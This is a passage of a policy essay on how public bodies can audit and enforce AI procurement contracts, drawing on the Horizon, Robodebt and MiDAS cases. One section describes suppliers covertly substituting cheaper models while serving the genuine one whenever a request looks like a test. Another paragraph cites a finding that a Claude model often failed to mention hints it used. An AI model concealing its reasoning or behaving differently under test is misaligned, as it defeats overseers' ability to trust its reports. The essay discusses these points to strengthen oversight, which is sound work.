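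Complete transaction data might not have been enough either. Fujitsu told the inquiry it could not confirm that the data alone would let a postmaster work out whether Horizon was operating correctly. A list of transactions shows what the computer recorded, but a postmaster needed to know whether the record was wrong. Similarly, if an AI system misreads handwritten notes, its log may show a sensible decision based on the wrong words. The table therefore includes the original evidence and a list of known faults.

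The case of Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, shows how long records can matter. The Post Office sued him over a shortfall and obtained data from Fujitsu in 2005. Castleton lost in 2007 and went bankrupt. When the inquiry asked in 2023 for the original logs from one day in February 2004, they were no longer in Fujitsu's archive. Until 2004, the company kept audit data for 18 months. It then extended the period to seven years, and suspended deletion only in 2014. Patterson's staff found one CD covering three weeks in March and April 2004. Criminal trials may need even older evidence. According to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* (2026), police had eight suspects and did not expect any trials to begin before 2027 or 2028.

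A fixed ten-year period would not have covered all this. The contract should therefore stop the supplier from deleting anything connected with an open dispute or with a fault that might have affected other people's cases.

### A buyer that would rather not know

The Post Office had its own reasons for not looking closely at Horizon. In early 2010 managers proposed a full investigation of the system's reliability, with outside verification. Rob Wilson, the head of criminal law, objected. In an email quoted in Fujitsu's submissions, he pointed out that the Post Office would have to disclose the report to defendants as evidence undermining its cases. Wilson told the inquiry that he had not meant this as a reason to avoid investigating. Later that year, after a jury convicted the postmaster Seema Misra, the sender of an internal email hoped the case would "dissuade other Defendants from jumping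 on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

Some investigators also had bonuses linked to prosecutions and to recovering missing money. The inquiry asked one of them, Gary Thomas, whether the bonuses had influenced how he investigated. He answered that he would "probably be lying" if he said no.

A department that has used an AI system to refuse thousands of claims may have a reason not to look for faults in it, because proof of a fault would mean reopening them all. Audit rights that only the buyer can use are therefore not enough. Claimants, courts and the state auditor need rights of their own, and the contract should let them deal with the supplier directly.

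The Post Office has also found it hard to leave Fujitsu. It extended the company's contract several times after the High Court ruled in 2019 that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. In June 2026 it postponed signing the contract for a replacement, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026). A buyer in this position can demand records, but the supplier has less reason to comply because it knows it is not about to lose the work.

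### Checking which model answered

An AI buyer, unlike the Post Office, has to check whether the supplier is using the product it sold. An integrator or reseller can send some requests to a cheaper model and bill for the one in the contract. It could also use a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that the customer sees only text, and that a dishonest supplier can mix in substitute answers at random or use the proper model whenever a request looks like a test.

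Researchers have developed tests that look for small differences in how models write. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of test questions needed:

questions = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

Here *ε* is the share of requests that the supplier diverts to the substitute, *q* is the chance that one answer from the substitute reveals the substitution, and *δ* is the buyer's acceptable chance of missing it. Each question exposes the substitute with probability *εq*, so the chance that it goes undetected shrinks with each question.

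Suppose the buyer accepts a 5 percent chance of missing the substitution, and one in five of the substitute's answers gives it away.

| Share of requests diverted | Questions needed | Supplier's saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 30 | $75,000 |
| 10 percent | 150 | $15,000 |
| 1 percent | 1,500 | $1,500 |

The savings are based on the earlier example, in which the supplier would save $150,000 a year by using a weaker model for every claim. Large substitutions save the supplier the most but are the easiest to catch, which helps protect the buyer's budget. Claimants are less protected, because diverting even 10 percent of claims gives 100,000 people a weaker review.

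If only one answer in 50 reveals the substitute, the buyer needs ten times as many questions. Quantized copies can be this hard to spot. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared a small Qwen model with a less precise copy and found that detection depended heavily on the model and the question. A well-chosen question showed a real difference, but there was no general rule for choosing one.

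The other difficulty is false alarms, because an honest supplier may change the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's wording is, or add its own standard instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test designed to tolerate such changes. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the named model had written it. An honest change of settings shifts the whole batch of answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stay unusual at any temperature. The evaluation covered 143,955 responses from commercial services, including 26 honest ones. Rival tests required to accept the same range of honest settings could not detect a 10 percent substitution with 200 requests.

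Measuring surprise requires a copy of the named model, or at least access to its probabilities. This is easy for the open-weight models used in the study. With a closed model, a buyer can usually only compare the integrator's answers with those from the developer's own service.

A suspicious result should therefore prompt a closer inspection, not an automatic deduction. The supplier can settle the question by producing the developer's signed record of which model handled each request. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses a stronger method, which uses secure hardware that can prove what software it is running, but this works only if the supplier agrees to install it. These checks are useful only if the contract names the permitted models or requires notice of any change.

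### Why outside tests are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which means sending a model questions and reading its answers. With only that access, an auditor can find only the failures that somebody thinks to test for. With access to the weights, an auditor can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, or train it further to reveal hidden capabilities. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

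A benefits department rarely needs the model's weights. It wants to know how often decisions are wrong, and it can measure that by having independent staff decide a sample of cases again. It would gain much more from the supplier's internal test results, prompts and fault list than from the weights. These are easy to hand over and would help testers decide where to look. A department that uses AI for something more dangerous, such as controlling a power grid, has a better case for deeper access.

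### What the American rules provide

Vought's memorandum requires contracts to let agencies monitor and evaluate an AI system regularly, for example every quarter. Agencies must use test data they have defined themselves, which should resemble real cases as closely as possible and be inaccessible to the supplier. The supplier must provide the access and time needed for testing. An agency may let the supplier run the tests instead, but it must supervise closely and ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or repeat, where practicable.

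The rule on hidden data is sound but hard to follow completely, because an agency that tests a model on the supplier's computers gives the supplier every question, though not the correct answers. The agency should replace the questions regularly and ban the supplier from using them to improve its system. Vought suggests that agencies evaluating bids consider a testing environment on their own networks, which avoids the problem if the supplier is willing to install its system there.

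The memorandum also prohibits contract terms that stop an agency from sharing test results internally. It does not mention claimants, courts or the public, so an agency should make sure its contract allows disclosure to them too. Otherwise outsiders may have to sue, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation did for the WISeR records.

GSA's final clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", as Will reported. Contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods on request. They must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. These rights are useful, but the open-ended list of assessment factors gives a supplier little idea of what it must achieve. An agency buying a claims system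 should add its own measures, such as the error rate among refused claims.

The June draft also required contractors to disclose a system's intermediate steps. For a claims system, a record of these steps might show that it opened the application, searched for two medical letters, found one and recommended refusal. A reviewer can then see that a letter is missing. But the record doesn't show why the model gave more weight to one sentence than another, and the model's written reasoning may not show it either. When Anthropic put hints in test questions in 2025, its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model mentioned using a hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it used one. A reviewer should therefore check whether the evidence and the rules support the decision, and use the model's explanation as a guide to what to investigate.

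### Trade secrets, security and other customers

Integrators object that they cannot provide records they do not have. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell to the US government, told GSA that most contractors use another company's model and cannot force its owner to provide audit logs or intermediate steps. It asked GSA to excuse contractors when a model's owner refuses. The difficulty is real, but excusing the contractor would leave nobody responsible. An integrator can record every request it sends and every answer it receives, whatever the developer's terms. For other records, the department can ask bidders to show before the award what their developer will provide, and prefer those who can offer more.

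Small suppliers have a different complaint, about secret tests. Under the June draft, the government did not have to reveal its testing methods unless it was ending a contract over the results. The software trade group ACT wanted a general description of the tests when the contract is signed, and reasonable time to fix any failure. It accepted that publishing the actual tests would let companies tune their systems to them. ACT's proposal seems a fair compromise. The buyer should publish what it will measure and the pass mark, but keep the test cases hidden.

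Trade secrets are the most common ground for refusing access. The June draft exempted them from its documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring. Such an exemption is risky because the supplier usually decides what to call a secret. A contract can instead limit who sees a record containing trade secrets and what they may do with it, without letting the supplier withhold it from everyone.

Courts have handled requests to inspect companies' software for years. In New Jersey, drivers accused of drunk driving wanted to examine the software in a breathalyser made by the German company Dräger. After the state supreme court intervened, two outside firms reviewed the code and found an error that could give a wrong final result when a driver had to take a third test. In 2008 the court ordered a correction and accepted the machine as generally reliable, and Dräger stayed in business.

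Limited access may not be enough for an audit, though. Houston's school district scored its teachers with secret software from the company SAS and used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss. The teachers' expert saw some of the material under a court order but could not reproduce the scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim go forward, reasoning that a district that cannot use a secret formula fairly should stop using it, which would let the company keep its secret. Before signing, a buyer should check that an independent expert with the promised access can reproduce a sample of decisions.

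Suppliers also worry that audits will leak security details or other customers' information. A secure room addresses much of this concern. The auditor works on the supplier's premises or a locked-down computer, cannot copy files, and takes away only findings that both sides have checked for confidential details. A witness statement published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) describes an isolated, access-controlled room that Fujitsu used for audit queries. But Fujitsu's own staff did the work there, so the Post Office had to trust their results. In an AI contract, the auditor should do this work.

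To protect other customers, the supplier should keep each customer's logs separate from the start. If the buyer repays computing costs that several customers share, an independent accountant can check how the supplier divided them and report only the buyer's share. When they sign the contract, both sides should approve a short list of auditors that excludes the supplier's competitors, so that they do not spend months arguing over which auditor to use.

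### Making sure audits happen

The Post Office's unused right suggests that audits should run on a schedule, not only when someone becomes suspicious. A department could match the bill against its own case records every month, test the model every quarter and after each change, and review subcontractors once a year. It should also ask for 20 random case files every week. If the supplier takes three weeks to find them, the department will know long before it needs a file for a court hearing. Each sample should include a few old cases, to catch gaps like the one in Fujitsu's tapes.

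The people who audit the system should not answer to a manager who bought it or whose targets depend on it. They should report their findings to the department's own auditors and send a copy to the state auditor, so that an embarrassing result is harder to hide.

If the supplier cannot produce the file for a sampled decision, the department should count that decision as an error, which gives the supplier a financial reason to keep its records. If 12 files are missing from a sample of 400, the estimated error rate rises by three percentage points. With 100,000 decisions a year and the £133 deduction per error from the earlier example, the supplier loses about £400,000 a year.

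Refusing an audit must also cost the supplier more than it could gain by avoiding one. In an earlier example, a supplier on a $5 million contract gained $480,000 a year from needless repeat reviews. If the department withholds 10 percent of each monthly bill, or about $42,000, the supplier could refuse an audit for 11 months and still lose less than it gained. If the department withholds the whole bill, the supplier's losses exceed that gain in the second month. The contract could let the department withhold 10 percent after five working days without access and 100 percent after 30, and keep the money if the supplier has not given access within 90 days.

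A supplier will sometimes be right to refuse, for instance if the auditor asks for another customer's files. The withheld money should therefore go into a separate account until an adjudicator named in the contract makes a decision, with a limit of ten working days. If the supplier wins, it gets the money with interest.

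## Enforcing the contract, and deciding when not to outsource

A contract can give a public body every right it needs, but its staff have to use them. According to Route Fifty's *The Poor Performance of Performance Contracts* (2020), San Diego hired a company to trim 44,000 street trees a year, and the city's auditor found in 2019 that the city could not tell whether the company was meeting that target. Checking whether an AI service makes correct benefit decisions is much harder than counting trimmed trees.

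### Why buyers don't use their rights

The most obvious reason is a shortage of people who can check the work. The British government spends about £14 billion a year with technology suppliers, but only 15 of its 6,000 commercial staff manage those suppliers full time, according to *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues* (Markson, 2025). Other staff do some of this work alongside their main jobs. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of prediction software that suppliers control, points out that agencies without technical experts often see buying as their only option. The agencies least able to check an AI system may therefore be the most likely to buy one.

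A buyer that finds poor work may still waive the penalty. Suppose a department is entitled to deduct £300,000, and the supplier warns that it would then have to take engineers off the backlog. The manager in charge will be blamed if the backlog grows, while the £300,000 may go back to the Treasury. The manager therefore has a reason to waive the deduction, but the supplier will then expect the same next time. If the supplier expects the department to waive half of all deductions, the £133 minimum deduction per error in the earlier example rises to £266.

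Nobody seems to know how common such waivers are. *A Closer Look at Contract Accountability* (Girth, 2014) noted how little research there was on the decisions public managers make once a contract is running. To make waivers harder to grant, a department can apply deductions automatically, spend the deducted money on repairing the service, and require that someone outside the service approve any waiver and publish the reasons.

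Suppliers can also earn a lot from changes made after a contract is signed. A 2025 federal law requires most US states to tie some adults' Medicaid coverage to work, so those states have to change their eligibility software. KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* found that companies estimated the changes would cost at least $45.6 million in five states. Deloitte estimated that two of the changes in Wisconsin would cost nearly $6 million. In Georgia, it estimated that 35 changes requested in 2023 would take more than 104,000 hours, or about 3,000 each.

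Some of these changes may be that complicated. But the states have little reason to bargain, because the federal government pays 90 percent of the cost of developing these systems, as KFF Health News reported. If Wisconsin negotiated 10 percent off a $6 million change, taxpayers would save $600,000, but the state would keep only $60,000. It would lose money if the negotiation took $100,000 of its staff's time.

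### When the buyer wants the wrong result

A department may want fewer approvals because its budget is tight, or more fraud cases because ministers have promised them. Deducting money from the contractor's payment for wrongful refusals won't help if the department would rather not find those refusals.

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency hired a company to build and run MiDAS, an automated fraud-detection system. Over the next two years the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, report that 93 percent of its accusations were false and that the contract had no meaningful provision for independent performance audits. The agency had no financial reason to want audits, because state law let it reclaim the benefits and add a penalty of up to four times their amount.

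Secrecy can suit both the agency and the supplier too. An Idaho agency refused to reveal the formula it used to set people's benefits, saying it was the supplier's trade secret. It can also be unclear which of them is responsible for errors. After KFF Health News' *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* described faults in several states, Deloitte denied that its systems routinely caused such refusals and added that the states own the systems. The contract should therefore specify who must correct each kind of error.

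### What federal agencies fail to record

GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA, under contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. It also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce. Besides the problems with expertise, costs and data rights described earlier, officials at all five agencies had trouble buying quickly enough to keep up with the technology, writing requirements and contract terms, and testing systems before and after the award. GAO relied on interviews for these findings, so they show which problems are common but not how much each one costs.

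Agencies also fail to learn from each other's purchases, which is the weakness GAO's recommendations address. None of the four agencies with purchases in the sample had a policy requiring staff to record what they learned. Veterans Affairs tested software that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, and dropped it in January 2023 because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. Nobody wrote down the lessons, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency noticed that a system for assessing disaster damage had trouble telling different kinds of homes apart. They told the supplier but kept no record for colleagues, and the agency went on using the supplier for another 12 months.

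Officials at all four agencies told GAO that they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI. This puts buyers at a disadvantage, because a supplier that sells to 20 agencies can learn from every negotiation. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons, including useful contract clauses.

After early trouble with vague requirements, the military's Maven programme added performance measures to later contracts. It also gave several companies small contracts so that it could test their systems before committing to a large one.

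### How cities buy AI

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities. The study found that the cities acquired most of their AI without a competitive tender. Staff bought subscriptions with government purchasing cards, used free tools, accepted donations, or joined a contract that another government had negotiated.

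Cities usually let staff make small purchases without review because a cheap purchase puts little money at risk. But a free transcription tool can send residents' private information to its supplier. In one city, the IT department often learned about small purchases only after staff had made them. Better contract templates don't help with these purchases because nobody negotiates the terms.

Cities that did question their suppliers often got no answer. Suppliers refused to give accuracy figures for different groups of people or to disclose whether they would train their models on city data. Some added AI features to software that a city already used and would not let the city opt out. One city that had trouble reaching its supplier discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

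Even a full answer can be hard to evaluate. One privacy manager wondered how her department would know whether a supplier's accuracy statistics were any good. The reviewer's authority also mattered. When a supplier told one IT director that basic performance figures were "proprietary", she refused the purchase because her city's policy required an AI review before buying. In cities where reviewers could only advise, purchases often went ahead despite their objections.

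Johnson and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, and large cities are over-represented. Small towns have fewer specialists and probably do worse.

### Fact sheets and reviews

San José's privacy staff had also met suppliers who were reluctant to answer questions. They invited other governments to work together, and about 50 agencies attended the first meeting in November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The resulting GovAI Coalition now has members in 900 agencies. Its free templates include contract terms that let a government monitor and audit an AI system, and a FactSheet with 23 questions for suppliers. Most cities Johnson and colleagues studied planned to use only the parts they considered most important.

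The FactSheet has had mixed results. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed sheets. Suppliers were best at describing what their product was for, and 16 earned the top score on that. Twenty-two received the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a figure. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test.

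The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable list, so suppliers have good reason to treat them as advertising. One supplier told the researchers that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Kuehnert and colleagues still consider the sheets a useful way to start a conversation, since a vague answer shows the buyer what to ask next. Buyers could get more from the sheets by letting suppliers answer sensitive questions privately and by writing the answers into the contract, so that a false accuracy figure becomes a breach. Buyers should also test suppliers' claims, as Chile's digital agency does in a separate trial environment, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*.

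San José also sorts its own purchases by risk. Its privacy office approves low-risk requests without further review. For high-risk ones, it carries out an impact assessment, requires a FactSheet, and arranges testing and monitoring. Such a review can cover free tools and small subscriptions, which tendering rules miss. But neither Kim and Kesari nor Johnson and colleagues measured whether reviewed systems later made fewer mistakes.

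### Publishing performance in Britain

The UK's Procurement Act uses publicity to encourage enforcement. The government's *Guidance* on performance notices explains that a public body must generally set at least three performance measures for a contract worth more than £5 million. At least once a year, it must publish the supplier's rating on three of them, from "good" to "inadequate". It must also publish a notice if the supplier has had a proper chance to improve and has failed to. Other public bodies may then exclude the supplier from their contracts for up to five years if the problem is likely to recur.

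These publication duties took effect only on 1 January 2026, according to *New legislative requirements under the Procurement Act 2023*. Open Contracting Partnership's *The UK Procurement Act one year on* (2026) found performance measures in the records of 4.7 percent of all contracts and 28 percent of those above £5 million. Many of the rest may be exempt, because the rule does not cover frameworks, concessions or "light touch" contracts, such as those for many health and social services. According to Ward Hadaway's *First Contract Performance Notice published*, the first published rating was a "good" for a £432,000 contract to supply uniforms to the University of Sheffield, though the contract was too small to need a rating. A contract signed in late 2026 may not need a rating until late 2027, so it is too early to tell whether publication improves services.

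A weakness of this design is that the public body chooses which measures to publish and gives the rating itself, and a bad rating may embarrass the officials who picked the supplier. A claims system could be rated "good" for speed, cost and customer satisfaction while wrongly refusing thousands of people. A department that buys such a system should publish the error rate among refusals as one of its three measures and have independent reviewers calculate it.

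### Buying together

A small city rarely spends enough to make a large supplier change its standard terms. American states often deal with this through cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it. More than four-fifths of the state AI contracts in a 2023 collection by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, came through a single cooperative programme.

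Buying together gives states more bargaining power, but it also spreads any weak terms. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and found that 77 percent were standard boilerplate. Terms on transparency, including audit rights, made up 5.3 percent, and terms on fairness and accountability made up 2.4 percent. These percentages are a rough measure of protection, since one strong audit clause protects a state more than ten weak ones. But if the lead state leaves out that clause, every state that joins goes without it, and the average contract in the 2023 collection lasted seven years.

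Central bargaining can also lower prices. Healthcare Dive reported that CMS had published a list of ten companies, including Deloitte, that had agreed to help states with the new Medicaid rules at low or no cost. States should check what happens when these offers end, as with the $1 OneGov deals.

A joint contract works best when it sets minimum terms that each member may strengthen but not weaken. If 50 cities split a $500,000 bill for legal and technical advice equally, each pays $10,000. They could also share test cases and audit results, so that when one city finds a fault, the other 49 learn about it.

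### Contracts or legislation

Some questions may be too important to leave to contracts. Tillipman (2026) argues this about the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. Congress has not settled how the military may use AI for surveillance and targeting, so the rules depend largely on what each company negotiates. Those terms bind only the two parties and can change quickly. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon in late February 2026 and amended it within days after public criticism.

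The amended agreement prohibits "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. Tillipman points out that this may not cover information about Americans that the system collects while doing something else. The government also decides, at least at first, what the law allows. A company that disagrees can usually seek a remedy only months or years later, after the surveillance has happened.

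OpenAI says the Pentagon can reach the system only through the cloud, and that OpenAI keeps control of access, monitoring and enforcement. These controls might block a forbidden use as it occurs, and Tillipman accepts that they may be the most meaningful protection available. But the Pentagon had told its staff to seek models without such restrictions, and a company that insists on them may lose the work to a competitor that doesn't.

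Kim and Kesari take a more hopeful view of contracts. State legislatures are slow to regulate AI, while a purchasing office can demand testing and audit rights in the next contract it signs. The same few companies sell to many states, so a term that one state wins may be easier for others to get.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different kinds of terms. Kim and Kesari want terms that let a government control its supplier, which can work well if the government chooses to enforce them. The Pentagon agreements rely on a supplier to restrain its own customer, which is much harder. Contracts are therefore a good place to set terms for prices, testing and records, but legislation should limit what a government may do to people. A law also binds buyers that would never have agreed to the same term in a contract. For example, any Californian city could have stopped paying camera companies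 by the ticket, but the cities that liked the arrangement kept it until a statute prohibited it.

### Robodebt

Governments can also do serious harm when no supplier is involved. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the welfare agency compared benefit records with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the recipient sent no further evidence, the system spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

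Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while they were out of work, so the system calculated that they owed money. They had to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

The pressure to raise debts came from the government's budget, which assumed savings of about A$1.7 billion. No supplier earned a bonus for each debt the system raised, although private debt collectors later received commission on what they recovered. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

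A department with a savings target is in much the same position as the contractor in Hart and colleagues' model, because it gets the credit for the saving while others suffer the damage. In one respect it is harder to control than a contractor, because there is no bill to deduct money from. In-house work needs the same independent samples, case records and outside audits as a supplier's work. Officials who decide cases should not have targets for savings or refusals.

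### Deciding what to keep in-house

Few public bodies can build their own AI model, and five of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied could not develop any AI themselves. But a department can buy access to a model and still write the instructions, own the test cases and make the decisions with its own staff. It should work through these questions before it invites bids:

1. **Is the task lawful, and should the government do it at all?** Robodebt failed here, and no choice of supplier would have fixed it.
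2. **Can the department specify good work and afford to check it?** If it can't, a supplier can cut quality without breaking the contract.
3. **How much harm could a cheaper service do?** The department should compare that harm with what it expects to save by outsourcing.
4. **Can the people affected go elsewhere?** Customers who can leave give a supplier a reason to keep quality up, but a benefit claimant cannot choose another benefits office.
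5. **Would the department's own staff do better?** It should compare the supplier with the team it could realistically hire, and run both on the same test cases if it can.
6. **Can it divide the task?** It may be able to buy the safe part and keep the rest.

The second and third questions are connected. Suppose outsourcing a million benefit decisions a year would save $1 million, and each wrongful refusal does $500 worth of harm. The saving disappears if the supplier makes 2,000 more wrongful refusals than the department's own staff would, a rise of only 0.2 percentage points in the overall error rate. Reviewers would have to decide about 45,600 cases again to measure an error rate of about 5 percent that precisely, so the department could easily cause harm worth more than the saving without ever finding out.

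| | Document search for staff | Translation for the public | Refusal of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the buyer check quality? | Yes, staff can open the document | Partly, by having bilingual reviewers check samples | Only by deciding cases again |
| What could cheap work do? | Waste time, or sometimes miss a file | Give someone the wrong date or instruction | Leave someone without income for months |
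| Can users go elsewhere? | Yes, they can search another way | Sometimes, if an interpreter is available | No |
| Reasonable choice | Buy it | Buy it for routine information, with human checks on important letters | Keep the decision in-house |

Document search suits an ordinary short licence, as long as staff don't treat an empty result as proof that a file doesn't exist. Translation is harder, because the person who needs it usually can't tell whether it is right. Getting a museum's opening hours wrong does little harm, but someone given the wrong appeal deadline can lose their benefits. The department should have a qualified translator check letters that affect people's rights, and offer an interpreter to anyone who asks.

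For refusals, all the answers favour keeping the decision in-house, but the department can still buy software to collect the evidence, point out missing documents and approve clear cases, leaving officials to decide the others. If the software approved half of a million claims, and officials spent 20 minutes on each of the rest, the department would need about 104 full-time staff instead of 208. The department should pay the supplier the same for a claim that goes to an official as for one the software approves, and check samples of the automatic approvals. If it can't hire 104 officials, it should extend its deadlines or simplify the benefit rules before it lets a supplier refuse claims.
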